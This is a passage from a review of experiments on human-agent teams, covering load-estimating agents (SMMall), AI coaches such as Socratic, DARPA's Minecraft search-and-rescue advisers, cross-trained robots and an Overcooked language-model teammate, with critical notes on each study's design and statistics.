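When the number of targets rose from nine to twelve, the human-agent teams got worse while the human teams improved. Fan and colleagues believe the cadets relied too much on the agent. Its information could be up to 15 seconds old, so a crowd might have reached a school since the last report, and the agent did not predict such movements. The cadets did not know this. Officers in human teams had to watch the map and judge where a target was heading themselves.

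If this explanation is right, the cadets' model of their teammate lacked a fact they needed to judge when to check its work. A short briefing on the delay might have corrected their model without any change to the agent. However, the researchers arrived at the explanation after seeing the results, and the human-agent teams still made fewer of these errors at every level.

The group's next trial, reported in *NDM-based cognitive agents for supporting decision-making teams* (2010), used four types of team that varied in whether people or agents held the intelligence and command roles. NDM stands for naturalistic decision making, the study of how people decide in realistic settings. An agent in the intelligence role let its partner use the latest information, but might also have increased the partner's mental load. The group again warned that people in the command role should not rely too heavily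 on an agent's advice. People were better than agents at projecting how a situation would develop and at adapting to how much a teammate could handle.

The US Army has more recently experimented with generative AI in planning events and command exercises. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) write in *AI Command and Staff* that its effect on human thinking and decisions is unexplored.

### Estimating how busy a partner is

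In *Realistic Cognitive Load Modeling for Enhancing Shared Mental Models in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Fan and Yen (2007) presented SMMall ("Shared Mental Models for all"), a system that addresses the problem of people being too busy to read alerts. It pairs each person with an agent, which estimates the person's mental load and helps the pair exchange information with other pairs.

The agent cannot observe mental load directly, so it infers it from a memory task. Some cells on the person's screen flash for two seconds, and the person then clicks on the ones they remember. The agent uses a hidden Markov model, a statistical method for inferring a changing state from visible signs of it. The model has five levels of load, each of which makes some recall scores more likely than others. These are the likeliest scores in Fan and Yen's example:

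| Level of load | Likeliest number of cells recalled | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0: negligible | 9 or more | 0.80 |
| 1: slight | 8 | 0.70 |
| 2: fair | 6 or 7 | 0.85 |
| 3: heavy | 4 or 5 | 0.70 |
| 4: overloaded | 1 or 2 | 0.60 |

The model also contains the probability of moving from each level to every other, and rules out jumps of more than two levels in one step. The agent calculates the most likely sequence of levels from the recent recall scores. It then scores each level in the sequence, giving more weight to recent steps and less to levels far from its previous estimate. If the sequence is s₁, …, s_w and the previous estimate is ε, the score of level s is the sum of η_j · e^(−|s − ε|) over the steps j where s_j = s. The weights η_j are proportional to e^j and add up to 1.

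Suppose the agent uses three steps, weighted 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, and its previous estimate was level 2. The person then has one very poor result, and the most likely sequence is 2, 2, 4. Level 2 scores 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.33. Level 4 is two levels from the previous estimate, so its weight is multiplied by e^(−2), about 0.135, and it scores 0.67 × 0.135 = 0.09. The estimate stays at 2. If the next result is just as poor and the sequence becomes 2, 4, 4, level 2 scores 0.09 and level 4 scores 0.91 × 0.135 = 0.12, so the estimate changes to level 4, meaning the person is overloaded.

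This method prevents a single lapse from changing the estimate, but it cannot distinguish overload from boredom or distraction, which also reduce recall. Fan and Yen acknowledge that the model is extremely difficult to validate because nobody can reliably detect a person's actual mental load.

### The shared belief map

Each person in an SMMall team sees a table called a shared belief map. It has a row for each team member and a column for each type of information, and the colour of a cell shows how many items of that type the member holds. Different colours in the same column suggest that one member lacks something another has. The person can click on a cell to send its contents to chosen teammates. Curves below the map show the estimated load of each person and each pair, to help the sender judge when to share.

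Fan and Yen measured how much information a team shared as an overlap percentage. For each type of information, they divided the number of items that all members held by the number that at least one member held, then averaged the results. For two members, the ratio is the same as in the Pathfinder score, but it compares facts about the current situation instead of links between concepts.

Suppose a team of four has three types of information:

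| Type | Who holds it | Held by all | Held by anyone | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roadblocks | All four know of the same three, and one knows of a fourth | 3 | 4 | 75% |
| Crowds | Three members know of five, and the other knows of two of these | 2 | 5 | 40% |
| Supplies | Two members know of two deliveries, and the others know of neither | 0 | 2 | 0% |

The team's overlap is the average, 38%. If one of the two uninformed members learns about both deliveries, the overlap stays at 38%, because the other still lacks both facts. If both members learn about them, it rises to 72%. The measure therefore rewards telling everyone, even when only one person can use the information. It also scores a false report that everyone holds as highly as a true one.

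### Testing the load estimates

Fan and Yen tested SMMall with teams of four human-agent pairs and with teams of four agents. Each run had 45 steps of 15 seconds. At every step, new items appeared in the flashing cells, and members could share them only before the step ended. Teams followed one of three policies:

- They ignored the load estimates.
- They considered the estimates when deciding whom to tell.
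- They also divided each group message into separate messages for teammates with different levels of load.

Each member could send at most 6, 8 or 10 items of information per step, depending on the condition. Combining three policies, three capacities and two kinds of team gave 18 conditions, and the researchers ran ten scenarios in each. They recruited 30 people for the teams of pairs. Those teams played 90 runs, so at least some people must have taken part several times.

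Teams that considered the load estimates had more overlap than teams that ignored them, at every capacity. The benefit increased with capacity and appeared both in teams of human-agent pairs and in teams of agents alone. In most conditions, overlap settled after about 20 steps, but it kept falling in a comparison team that shared nothing. Overlap stayed below about 30% in teams of pairs and above about 35% in teams of agents alone. Fan and Yen report no significance tests for these differences.

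The rules of the experiment made part of this benefit automatic. An agent discarded every incoming message when its pair's estimated load was at the top level, and processed half of them at the middle level. A pair that did not send messages to an overloaded teammate could also process everything that teammate sent. Members who used the estimates therefore wasted fewer messages, whether or not the estimates matched anyone's real mental load. Even random numbers could have produced a benefit if the software had shown them to teammates and used them to decide when to discard messages.

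To support the load model indirectly, Fan and Yen examined how useful people's sharing was at each of the five levels of load. In teams that could see the load curves, sharing became less useful as estimated load rose, with a correlation of −0.948. But this correlation is based on only five averages, and people had to share the contents of the same cells they had to remember, so someone who forgot which cells had flashed would do badly at both tasks, regardless of load.

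Agent teams that divided messages by estimated load had less overlap across the whole team than those that ignored the estimates. Fan and Yen's explanation is that when A sends a fact to B and C together, each also learns that the other has it. If A sends the fact to them separately, they need further communication to find this out.

Fan and Yen also found that divided messages helped subgroups, and *Modeling cognitive loads for evolving shared mental models in human-agent collaboration* (2011), the later journal paper on SMMall, repeats this conclusion. They measured subgroup sharing by squaring the difference between each pair of members' overlap and the whole team's, then adding up the results for all pairs. This total can rise just because the whole team shares less. If two members' overlap stays at 50% while the team's falls from 25% to 20%, the difference grows from 25 points to 30.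 Some of the apparent benefit to subgroups could have arisen this way.

Overlap was also the main outcome of the experiment. The teams had no decision to make with the information they shared, so more overlap could not lead to better or worse choices. A monitoring agent calculated the overlap percentage from the information stored by the team's agents, so SMMall increased the similarity of the agents' databases. The percentage did not measure what people knew, and their only memory test was about which cells had flashed.

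In a more recent experiment, reported in *Online Human Workload Detection for Behavior Adaptation in Autonomous Robot Teammates*, Aygun, Fu and colleagues (2026) had two people and two autonomous robots work together on a complex pair of tasks. Teams performed better when the robots adapted their behaviour to the people's mental load. This supports the idea of estimating a partner's load, but the estimate is one-sided, in that a robot can wait until a person is less busy even if that person doesn't know why it is waiting.

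## Trials of agents that watch a team and point out misalignment

The R-CAST agents did part of their team's work. Other researchers have built an agent that they call a coach, because it watches the team but doesn't do any of the work itself. It infers what each member intends to do next, checks whether those intentions fit together, and points out only the mismatches that are likely to do significant harm.

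### Spotting a misunderstanding in surgery

Patients having heart surgery receive heparin to stop their blood from clotting, and near the end an anaesthetist reverses it with protamine. Protamine has to go in over five to ten minutes because one large dose can cause a life-threatening reaction. Trainees can mistakenly give it all at once because that is how heparin is given, and a sterile drape hides the mistake from the surgeon. In *Towards an AI Coach to Infer Team Mental Model Alignment in Healthcare*, Seo, Shah and colleagues (2021) simulated this situation to test whether software could detect the misunderstanding before it caused harm.

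The coach considers each possible understanding x that a team member might have. It starts with a prior probability for x, then multiplies it by the probability that someone with that understanding would have taken each action the coach has seen:

p(x | actions) ∝ p(x) × π(a₁ | s₁, x) × π(a₂ | s₂, x) × …

Here s is the situation, a is the member's action and π is the probability of that action. If the most likely x differs between members, the coach reports a misalignment.

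Seo and colleagues assumed that trainees who understood the procedure would communicate more, so before the surgeon asks for protamine, the main clue to whether a trainee is mistaken is how much the trainee talks. For example, if a trainee who understands speaks at 60% of time steps, a mistaken one speaks at 30%, and both are equally likely at first, then three silent steps raise the probability that the trainee is mistaken from 50% to 84%.

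The trainee was mistaken in 155 of 300 simulated operations. The coach detected 119 of these cases (76.8%) when the surgeon made the request. Its overall accuracy was 66.3%, which implies about 65 false alarms in the 145 operations without a misunderstanding. Seo and colleagues consider false alarms less important when the aim is to prevent harm, but a surgical team might start ignoring the coach if it raised false alarms in almost half of the operations without a misunderstanding.

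In a second simulation, a nurse had to fetch either sutures or a scalpel and could misunderstand which one a colleague wanted. The coach detected 75.9% of these misunderstandings from the seven time steps around the request. With the complete sequence it detected 98.5%, but by then it was too late to prevent the error.

These are best-case results because the coach used the same action probabilities that generated the simulated behaviour. For a real team, it would have to learn those probabilities.

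### Deciding when to interrupt

Seo, Han and Unhelkar (2023), in *Automated Task-Time Interventions to Improve Teamwork using Imitation Learning*, presented the Task-time Interventions for Improving Collaboration (TIC) framework. TIC learns how team members behave from recordings of earlier attempts at a task. It also estimates whether correcting a mismatch is worth interrupting the team.

The researchers tested TIC on teams of software agents in four tasks: moving boxes, clearing rubbish, and rescuing people from a flood and a blackout. They define a member's mental state as the sub-task that the member wants to do next, which is much narrower than what psychologists mean by a mental model. With the most training data, TIC inferred these intentions with over 80% accuracy in two tasks and around 60% in the other two.

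Teams that received instructions from a central planner at every step scored highest but were constantly interrupted. With a suitable threshold for speaking, TIC helped teams do better than those that received no help, while sending relatively few messages. No version of the intervention rule worked best everywhere. The agents accepted every recommendation, whereas people might ignore the coach or lose their concentration.

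### How Socratic works

*Socratic* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) adapts TIC to coach people. In one of its two tasks, a person and a robot must carry three heavy boxes to a truck. Lifting a box takes both of them, but they cannot communicate and each sees only the nearby part of the board. If they go to different boxes, both waste time.

Socratic represents the task as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), a standard mathematical model of several members acting on different partial views. The model specifies the possible situations and actions, the probability that an action leads to each new situation, what each member can observe, and the reward the team shares. The coach sees the whole board but cannot see intentions, so it treats them as hidden variables.

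The researchers had 40 participants play four rounds of each task with a robot, which produced 160 recordings per task. Participants clicked on their intended destination as they played, then corrected any mistakes while watching a replay. Labelling intentions is laborious, so the researchers trained Socratic with only 30% of the labels to test whether that would be enough. From these recordings, Socratic learned how likely a person with a given intention is to take each action, and how likely they are to change their mind.

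During a task, the coach updates its estimate after every move, which is called filtering. Suppose a player is equally likely to be heading for box 1 on the left or box 2 on the right. In the learned model, players step left 80% of the time when heading for box 1 and 20% of the time when heading for box 2, and they switch to the other box after 10% of moves. If the player steps left, the probability of box 1 rises to 0.80, and allowing for a switch reduces it to (0.80 × 0.9) + (0.20 × 0.1) = 0.74. A second step left raises it to 0.84, again allowing for a switch.

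The coach then compares two expected scores. One, g(x̂ | s), assumes that the members continue with their most likely current intentions, x̂. The other, g(x\* | s), assumes that they adopt the best combination of intentions, x\*. It intervenes if

g(x\* | s) − g(x̂ | s) > c + δ

where c is the cost of an interruption and δ is an extra threshold that prevents interruptions for small gains.

In the box-moving task, the score is 150 minus the number of steps the team takes. The researchers set c to 1, for the step lost to the interruption, and δ to 5, so the coach intervenes only if it expects to save more than six steps. Suppose the player is heading for box 1 and the robot for box 2, and they are expected to finish at step 85, for a score of 65. If they could finish at step 73 by both going to box 2, for a score of 77, the expected gain is 12 points and the coach recommends box 2. If the boxes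 are close together and the mismatch would add only four steps, the coach does not intervene, even though the intentions still conflict.

After making a recommendation, the coach assumes a 90% chance that the player has accepted it. In the example, the coach's estimate of the probability that the player is heading for box 2 rises from 0.16 to about 0.92, and later moves can lower it again.

This rule rewards compatible intentions rather than identical ones. In the other task, a police car and a fire engine have 30 steps to rescue one person from a city hall, two from a campsite and four from a shopping mall. Either vehicle can handle the city hall or the campsite alone, but they must repair a bridge together to reach the mall. If both drivers head for the city hall, their intentions match but one vehicle is wasted. Socratic would interrupt them if it predicted a better result from splitting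 up, so it corrects poor plans as well as conflicting ones.

### Thirty coached players and thirty without a coach

Seo and colleagues first checked whether the learned model behaved like a person with a given intention. They simulated it 1,000 times for each destination and counted how often it completed the corresponding sub-task within 20 steps. It succeeded 79% of the time in the box-moving task and 58% in the flood task, with a low of 38% for the campsite. These figures measure how well the model acts on an intention, not how accurately the coach infers one from a person's moves.

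The researchers then recruited new participants online and randomly assigned them to play with or without Socratic's coaching. Of the 61 who finished, they analysed the first 30 in each group. Each person had a robot teammate and played one practice round and three test rounds of each task. When Socratic intervened, the game stopped until the player read the recommendation and clicked to confirm it. Players could ignore the advice.

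| | Moving boxes | Flood rescue |
|---|---|---|
| Average score with the coach | 90.8 | 6.1 |
| Average score without the coach | 78.6 | 5.3 |
| Average number of interventions | 3.9 | 2.3 |
| Players' average rating of the coach, out of 5 | 3.81 | 3.28 |

The box-moving scores include a one-point deduction for each intervention, so coached teams finished at least 12 steps sooner on average. Their scores also varied much less, with a standard deviation of 8.4 against 21.7, which suggests that the coach mainly prevented very slow rounds. In the flood task, coached teams rescued 0.8 more of the seven people on average.

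Both differences in score were statistically significant (p < 0.001 for the boxes and p < 0.01 for the flood), but these p-values appear to come from counting all 90 test rounds in each group as independent, although each person played three of them. With the published averages and standard deviations, a standard test on 30 people per group would give p-values of about 0.006 for the boxes and 0.06 for the flood. The true values probably lie between these and the published ones, because averaging each person's three rounds would remove some of the random variation. The evidence is good for the box-moving task and weaker for the flood.

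Players rated the coach on its intelligence, trustworthiness, timeliness and effectiveness, among other things. Positive ratings outnumbered negative ones on every item except timeliness in the flood task. One player complained that a late suggestion had wasted a few moves.

### Alignment or extra information

Socratic improved the scores without doing any of the team's physical work, but it also gave players information they lacked, since it could see the whole board and they could see only part of it. A player told to go to box 2 learned both where a remaining box was and that going there was a good plan. Software could give this advice using only the positions of the boxes, the player and the robot, without estimating anyone's intentions. Players could also think for as long as they liked during each interruption, which always counted as one step.

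A useful control group would get the same number of interruptions, each with a brief view of the whole board but no recommendation or mention of a mismatch. If players coached by Socratic still did better, neither the pause nor the view of the board could explain the difference. Another group could receive Socratic's recommendations at random moments, to test whether inferring intentions before intervening matters. Letting everyone see the whole board throughout would be less informative, because a player and a robot who can see each other would rarely go to different boxes by mistake.

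The study also did not measure whether the coach aligned teammates' intentions. The researchers could have done so by having players report their destinations, as in the training study, but they removed that feature from the second study. Coached players did not rate their team as significantly more fluent than uncoached players did in either the box task (3.43 against 3.23 out of 5) or the flood task (3.27 against 3.30). Seo and colleagues take the similar ratings as a sign that both groups had equally capable robots. The coached players therefore scored higher without a clear sense of working together better.

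Each team had only one human, so the trial could not test the original purpose of aligning the mental models of two people, such as a surgeon and an anaesthetist. Two people can both misunderstand a recommendation or argue about it.

### DARPA's advisers for search-and-rescue teams

DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded much larger trials with all-human teams in a four-year programme called Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams. It aimed to build advisers with an artificial theory of mind, the ability to infer what others believe, want or intend and act on it. The advisers were meant to help people work together, but not to solve the task for them.

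In the programme's third study, teams of three searched a partly collapsed building in the video game Minecraft. A medic diagnosed and stabilised victims, an engineer cleared rubble, and a transporter could detect victims from outside a room. Critically injured victims needed the medic and a teammate at the same time. Each team completed two 17-minute missions. The members talked freely to each other, while the adviser sent text messages.

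*Individual and team profiling to support theory of mind* (Bendell, Williams and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial's design. Of 113 teams, 15 had no adviser, 14 had a human adviser, and 84 had one of six AI advisers, each built by a different research group and assigned to 14 teams. The AI advisers could use surveys of each player's gaming experience, sense of direction and ability to read emotions from photographs of eyes. They were not given the victims' locations in advance, so their informational advantage was smaller than Socratic's.

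In *Effectiveness of Teamwork-Level Interventions* (Pynadath, Gurney and colleagues, 2023), even teams with human advisers did not perform significantly better than teams with no adviser. This makes the AI results harder to interpret, because advice may not have been able to help much with this task, or the groups may have been too small. With 14 or 15 teams in each group, an adviser would have to raise scores by about one standard deviation for the study to have a good chance of detecting the effect.

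Pynadath and colleagues at the University of Southern California (USC) built one of the six AI advisers and analysed 13 teams that used it. Those teams had the lowest mission scores in the study and were the worst at completing tasks they had started, although they scored best for collective effort. They had tended to score lower on gaming skill before the missions, which may explain part of the result.

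Unlike Socratic, the USC adviser had no model of the building or the rescue task. It used measures such as trust, anxiety and emerging leadership, supplied by other researchers' software, to estimate how well the team was coordinating, staying motivated and monitoring its progress. It then chose the message predicted to improve these processes most. Pynadath and colleagues set the strength of each connection in its model of the team by hand, with what they call "significant guesswork".

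They examined whether behaviour changed after particular messages. When the adviser pointed out that someone had not responded to a teammate's requests, these lapses became less frequent in 12 of 18 missions. This is weak evidence that the message worked. The adviser sent it when the problem was unusually bad, so some improvement was likely anyway, and 12 or more out of 18 would occur by chance about 12% of the time. A more general reminder to help a teammate with several unanswered requests was followed by improvement in only 2 of 20 missions.

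### When the adviser misunderstands the team

Teams often seemed not to notice the USC adviser's messages. *Improving Teamwork through a Decision-Theoretic Coach in a Minecraft Search-and-Rescue Game* (Pynadath, Gurney and colleagues, 2023) reports that one team acknowledged five of eight messages aloud, two teams acknowledged none, and the rest acknowledged one or two. Teams responded to reminders about the time left in 14 of 38 cases and never responded to praise. Participants distrusted all the AI advisers and gave the human ones much higher trust scores.

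The adviser also misread what the players were doing. Players could place markers on the floor to show, for example, that a room contained a victim or was blocked. The adviser treated these markers as requests for help, but players sometimes used them only to share information or remind themselves of something. In one case, the misalignment was between the adviser and the team. The adviser told the team to attend to the red player's requests, but when a teammate asked about them, the red player did not know of any.

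Similar advice to another team had a better result. A teammate asked the red player what they needed, the red player described a victim and its location, and the teammate went to treat the victim. In a third team, the same kind of message led a player to admit they had left an outdated marker. The adviser was wrong about the request, but its question cleared up a possible misunderstanding. An adviser can evidently help a team by prompting conversation, even when its model of the team is inaccurate.

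### What the advisers talked about

In *Artificial Social Intelligence in Action*, Williams, Bendell and colleagues (2023) sorted the messages from all six AI advisers by content and compared the mix each team received with the team's score in the second mission. The table shows three of the categories.

| Type of message | Share of all messages | Correlation with mission score |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing information, such as a victim's location | 3.2% | 0.32 |
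| Mission status, such as the time left | 6.5% | 0.25 |
| Motivation, such as "Great job" | 30.2% | −0.24 |

Encouragement was the most common of these types and the only one associated with lower scores. During one mission, an adviser sent "Keep going! Do your best teamwork" 38 times in 15 minutes. Messages like this could easily distract people who are trying to talk to each other. But an adviser might send more encouragement to teams that are already struggling, and the advisers that sent the most may have been worse in other ways.

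The pattern is not evidence that the benefits came from theory of mind. A simple program can report the time left or a victim's location without inferring anyone's beliefs, although it would need some model of the team to work out who lacks that information.

Bendell, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Interventions by Artificial Socially Intelligent Agents in Collaborative Environments*, analysed each adviser separately and found mixed results. With one adviser, teams that received a larger share of messages about using their role's abilities had higher scores (a correlation of 0.68). With the USC adviser, teams that received a larger share of messages about markers placed fewer of them (−0.60), the opposite of the intended result. Each correlation is based on about 14 teams, and the researchers tested many combinations without correcting for chance findings, so they present the results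 as exploratory.

The most favourable result comes from the 2024 paper by Bendell and colleagues, which considered all six AI advisers together. It reports that the advisers improved several mission outcomes for teams with low potential, as judged from surveys taken beforehand. Such teams might well have the most to gain from advice. But the comparison depends on only a few teams, because just 15 had no adviser and only some of those had low potential.

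### A later look at the teams' conversations

Jalal-Kamali, Gurney and colleagues (2026), in *TRIBE*, reanalyzed recordings from 111 of these teams. They used the words in each transcript to sort missions into eight clusters of similar conversation, ranked the clusters by average score, and tracked how teams moved between them in each tenth of a mission. Compared with teams that had no adviser, teams with any of the six AI advisers moved between clusters in a significantly different way, but teams with a human adviser did not.

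Teams without an adviser were expected to take 8.1 steps to get from the lowest-scoring cluster to the highest, compared with 11.2 for teams with the USC adviser and 12.7 for teams with a human adviser. Jalal-Kamali and colleagues conclude that the advice did not cause the difference, and that the study happened to assign better teams to the group without an adviser.

Their evidence cannot establish this, because they judged team quality from conversations during the missions. If an adviser disrupted a good team, that team would talk like a weaker one and be counted as weak from the start. The gaming scores that Pynadath and colleagues report avoid this problem because they were measured before the missions, and they do suggest that the USC adviser had weaker teams.

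### Bomb disposal and feedback after the task

The programme's fourth study further reduced the adviser's information advantage. Teams of three had to find and defuse bombs, many of which required tools that no single player could carry. *Artificial social intelligence in teamwork* (Bendell, Williams and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,095 missions by 276 people, some of whom played many times. The two AI advisers knew only as much about the bombs as the players had already discovered, and their designers barred them from telling players where to go. They could still point out when one player did not know something that another did.

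Bendell and colleagues found that teams with higher scores rated their own teamwork better, but a team's score explained only about 1% or less of the variation in how it rated the adviser. Users' opinions of an adviser are therefore a poor guide to whether it raised scores, and Socratic's favourable ratings are weak evidence that it helped. This does not affect Socratic's randomised comparison of scores. Bendell and colleagues' own analysis does not show whether having an adviser raised scores, because it compared different kinds of team.

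In ASU News' *Teaching AI about social intelligence through Minecraft* (2024), Adam Fouse of Aptima, a company that worked on the programme, described the AI's ability to provide the right information at the right time as "a bit limited". He said that an AI that could be a dynamic team member in real time was still in the future.

Language models have since made it easier to build a coach that can follow ordinary conversation. *Teaming in the AI Era* (2025) describes tAIfa, an agent that uses a language model to analyse a team's discussion on Slack. It sends individuals and the whole team a summary of their contributions and strengths, with suggestions for improvement. In a laboratory experiment that compared teams with and without this feedback, average task performance in the two groups was 60.4% and 62%. tAIfa gives feedback only at the end of a task, so it cannot correct a misunderstanding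 during the task.

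## Trials of agents that work as teammates and model their human partner

Some agents work on a task beside a person, unlike a coach such as Socratic, which stays outside it. Such an agent's model of the person can directly affect the result by changing what the agent does, and it may also make the agent easier for the person to predict. In the main experiments, results improved when the agent's behaviour changed substantially, but researchers have not traced any improvement to the person understanding the agent better.

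### A robot that learns by swapping jobs

People who cross-train learn a teammate's job by doing it. In *Human-Robot Cross-Training*, Nikolaidis and Shah (2013) applied this method to a team in which a person places three screws on a workbench and a robot drills them. Some people place all the screws before the robot starts drilling, while others want each screw drilled before they place the next.

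The robot represents the job as a Markov decision process, a simpler form of the model Socratic uses. R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a when the workbench is in state s, and T(s, a, s′) is the probability that state s′ follows. Only the person's next move is uncertain, so T is the robot's model of the person's job. The robot's model of its own job is its policy, which gives the action it calculates to be best in each state.

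Training alternates between two phases:

- In the forward phase, the person places screws and the robot drills. The robot counts what the person does in each state and updates T.
- In the rotation phase, the person drills and the robot places screws, choosing its moves according to T. Each time the person takes action a in state s, the robot adds a fixed amount r to R(s, a). It then recalculates its policy.

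Suppose the designer starts T with the equivalent of four observations, and the person places the next screw at once in two of them and waits in the other two. If the person then places it at once three times in a row, the estimated probability of placing it at once rises from 2/4 to 5/7, or 0.71. Suppose the robot starts with a reward of 5 for waiting and 3 for drilling when one screw is in place. If r is 4 and the person drills at that point, the reward for drilling rises to 7. The robot will then drill at that point in the next round, unless later rewards outweigh the difference.

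Nikolaidis and Shah recruited 36 people at MIT and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group cross-trained with the robot in a virtual workshop. In the other group, the robot always did the drilling and the person rated each of its actions as good, neutral or bad. Such ratings are a standard way to train a robot. Every robot started with a plan that clearly differed from its partner's preference. After training, each person did the job with the real robot.

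To measure similarity, the researchers asked each person what the robot should do at every stage of the job. The policies of cross-trained robots matched 96% of these choices on average, compared with 75% for robots trained by ratings (p < 0.01). Among the 28 people who kept the same preference throughout, cross-training also reduced the robot's uncertainty about the person's next move more than training by ratings did (p = 0.04). The researchers measured uncertainty as entropy, which is 1 bit when two moves are equally likely and about 0.47 bits when one of the two has a 90% chance.

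Work with the real robot also went more smoothly after cross-training. Nikolaidis and Shah compared the 20 people who liked to place the next screw while the robot drilled the previous one. In the cross-trained group, the person and robot moved at the same time for an average of 5.4 seconds, against 3.2 in the other group, and the person waited 7.2 seconds instead of 10.2. The paper describes this as 41% less waiting, but the difference between these averages is 29%. They did not evaluate completion time, because it depended largely on how each person chose to do the job.

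The difference may not have come from swapping jobs. When a person drills a screw, the robot sees what to do, while from a bad rating it learns only that its last action was wrong. To test the effect of swapping alone, experimenters could have both groups demonstrate the drilling and have the robot take over the person's job in only one group. The similarity score also measures how well the robot learned a preference, so someone could get a perfect score without understanding how the robot worked.

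### Two robots with one memory

In 2020, Gervits and colleagues compared teams whose robots shared a model with each other with teams whose robots did not. The idea of robots sharing a model is close to the framework of Scheutz, DeLoach and Adams. *Towards Genuine Robot Teammates*, a follow-up from Scheutz's laboratory by Edgar, Aygun and colleagues, reports that the shared model improved task performance and efficiency.

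In the follow-up, two robots use the same store of beliefs and goals. Each entry records the time and which robot created it, and entries for messages also record who spoke to whom. If one robot has just checked part of a building, the other can go elsewhere. The robots can also look up what the person has already heard, so they don't both report the same fault. But the person cannot see the store and has to ask the robots or wait for them to speak. The 2020 gain is therefore better evidence for sharing between robots than with a person.

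Edgar and colleagues gave every team robots with a shared model and varied how much the robots used it. Each participant wore a virtual-reality headset and worked with two robots on a simulated spaceship. Each of the ship's three wings had 24 power tubes that gradually broke down. The participant had to turn a tube off before a robot could fix it, and turn it on again afterward. Meanwhile, the participant had to record a rover's geological reports on a map in the central area.

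The robots behaved in one of three ways:

- Reactive robots patrolled silently and gave information only when asked.
- Active robots also reported damaged tubes, unless the person had heard about them recently.
- Proactive robots did this too, and then asked whether to repair the worst tube. If the person agreed but forgot to turn it off, they asked again.

Each participant played one seven-minute round with each kind of robot, in random order. The averages for the 23 people analysed were:

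| Measure | Reactive | Active | Proactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tubes repaired | 21% | 25% | 36% |
| Final power of the ship | 27 | 33 | 41 |
| Seconds to repair a tube | 183 | 178 | 162 |

Repair times include 200 seconds for every tube that nobody repaired, so they partly repeat the first row. Proactive robots did significantly better than reactive ones on all three measures, but active robots did not. This suggests that volunteering information was less useful than volunteering to act on it. A proactive robot also stayed in the area until the person answered, whereas an active robot might have left for another wing before the person gave an order.

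People's pupils widened less with active and proactive robots, a sign of lower mental load. The reported p-value of less than 0.0001 overstates this evidence because the test appears to treat 20 measurements from each of 15 people in each round as independent. The participants did not report a lower workload.

Since all the robots shared a model, this experiment cannot show how much the model contributed, but the proactive robots needed some record of what the person had heard and agreed to do. Edgar and colleagues suggest testing all three behaviours without the shared model, which would show whether a separate record in each robot works as well.

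### Measuring the software's model

Neither robot experiment used the psychologists' usual measures of a shared mental model. *Let's Think Together!* (Schelble, Flathmann and colleagues, 2022) assessed shared mental models, performance and trust in human-agent teams. Researchers doing any such study have to decide what to use as the software's model. The programmers can fill in the questionnaire for the software, but the score then measures how closely the person's model matches the programmers'. Researchers can instead compare people's expectations with the software's policy, as Nikolaidis and Shah did, or compare only the human members' models with one another.

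If a policy counts as a mental model, Nikolaidis and Shah came close in 2013 to measuring the models of both human and AI team members. The 2022 review of the field found no study that had measured both. Nikolaidis and Shah's measure covers only what the robot does at each step, so it would miss a disagreement about why the robot does it.

Related experiments show why researchers need to measure similarity and performance separately. In *Who/What is My Teammate?* (McNeese, Schelble and colleagues, 2021), mixed teams of people and AI agents outscored all-human teams, but members' ratings of their team's cognition did not predict its performance. *I See You* reports a similar advantage for mixed teams in NeoCITIES, an emergency-response simulation, and the teams with more than one agent did best. Mixed teams could have done better simply because the software was faster at the job, which was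 also a likely reason for much of R-CAST's advantage.

*I See You* also measured how similar members' mental models were. When members had more information about each other's locations, similarity tended to be higher in mixed teams but lower in all-human teams. This interaction was statistically significant, but the follow-up comparisons were inconclusive.

### A language-model agent in a burger kitchen

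Language models made it possible to build an agent that describes its partner in ordinary words. In *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested whether such a description helps, using a task based on the video game Overcooked. A person and an agent each controlled a cook in a ring-shaped kitchen with aisles so narrow that the cooks could block each other. They made three kinds of burger from bread, lettuce and beef, each worth 15 to 25 points, and lost 10 points for missing an order or serving the wrong item. A pan caught fire if nobody removed the cooked beef in time.

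Both players could see the whole kitchen, including what the other was carrying, but not each other's intentions. A cook who picks up bread might be making any of the three burgers, so two cooks can easily start on the same one.

The agent ran on GPT-4o mini, a small language model from OpenAI. The model was too slow to control every movement, so the agent normally followed fixed rules and prepared the order with the least time left. The language model could override these rules every 25 time steps, for example to put out a fire. Every 75 steps, the theory-of-mind module read the history of the game and wrote up to 100 words about the person's habits and how the agent should adapt. In one example, it wrote that the person seemed to put urgent orders first and to start with bread. A game lasted 500 steps, so the agent could revise this description about six times.

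Zhang and colleagues recruited 80 people through a university and kept 68 after excluding those who had missing data or played passively. They randomly assigned players to four groups, in which both partners, only the person, only the agent, or neither could send messages. Each player had three rounds with the theory-of-mind module on and three with it off. Players knew there were two kinds of agent, which had different colours, but not how else they differed.

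The outcome was each player's best score with each agent. These are the averages:

| Who could send messages | Players | Module off | Module on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 18 | 177.2 | 180.8 |
| Only the person | 17 | 175.6 | 168.5 |
| Only the agent | 17 | 168.5 | 169.7 |
| Both | 16 | 163.8 | 165.0 |

The module made no significant difference to the scores. The overall averages, weighted by the number of players, were 171.5 without it and 171.3 with it. Two-way messaging gave the lowest scores, about 15 points below the silent group, which is what the lowest-value burger is worth.

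The module slightly raised the agent's share of the work, by about two percentage points. Players agreed more strongly that the agent understood them, by about a third of a standard deviation (p < 0.001). Their sense that they understood the agent rose about half as much. Most said they noticed a difference between the agents, but they could not reliably tell which one understood people better.

These ratings measure how players felt. The researchers did not test whether players could predict the agent's next move, a test that would have shown directly whether their mental model of the agent had improved.

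### Why feeling understood did not raise the score

Players blamed messages for some of their difficulties. They moved with the keyboard but had to use the mouse to send one of 11 prepared messages, such as a request for bread. Those who received messages found it hard to pay attention to them while cooking and mostly watched what the agent did instead. But some who read them said they avoided work that the agent had already claimed.

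The burden of sending messages cannot explain the whole pattern, because the great majority of players sent fewer than one message per game on average. Players in the group where only the person could send messages received none and sent very few, so they played under almost the same conditions as the silent group. They still scored about seven points less on average. With 16 to 18 people in each group, differences between the players may account for part of the gap.

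The task also moved too fast for theory of mind to help much. A person can change plans in a second or two, while the agent's description of the person could be up to 75 steps old. Both players could also see much of the relevant information, so an agent that saw a person chopping lettuce, for example, could leave that job to them without a model of their habits.

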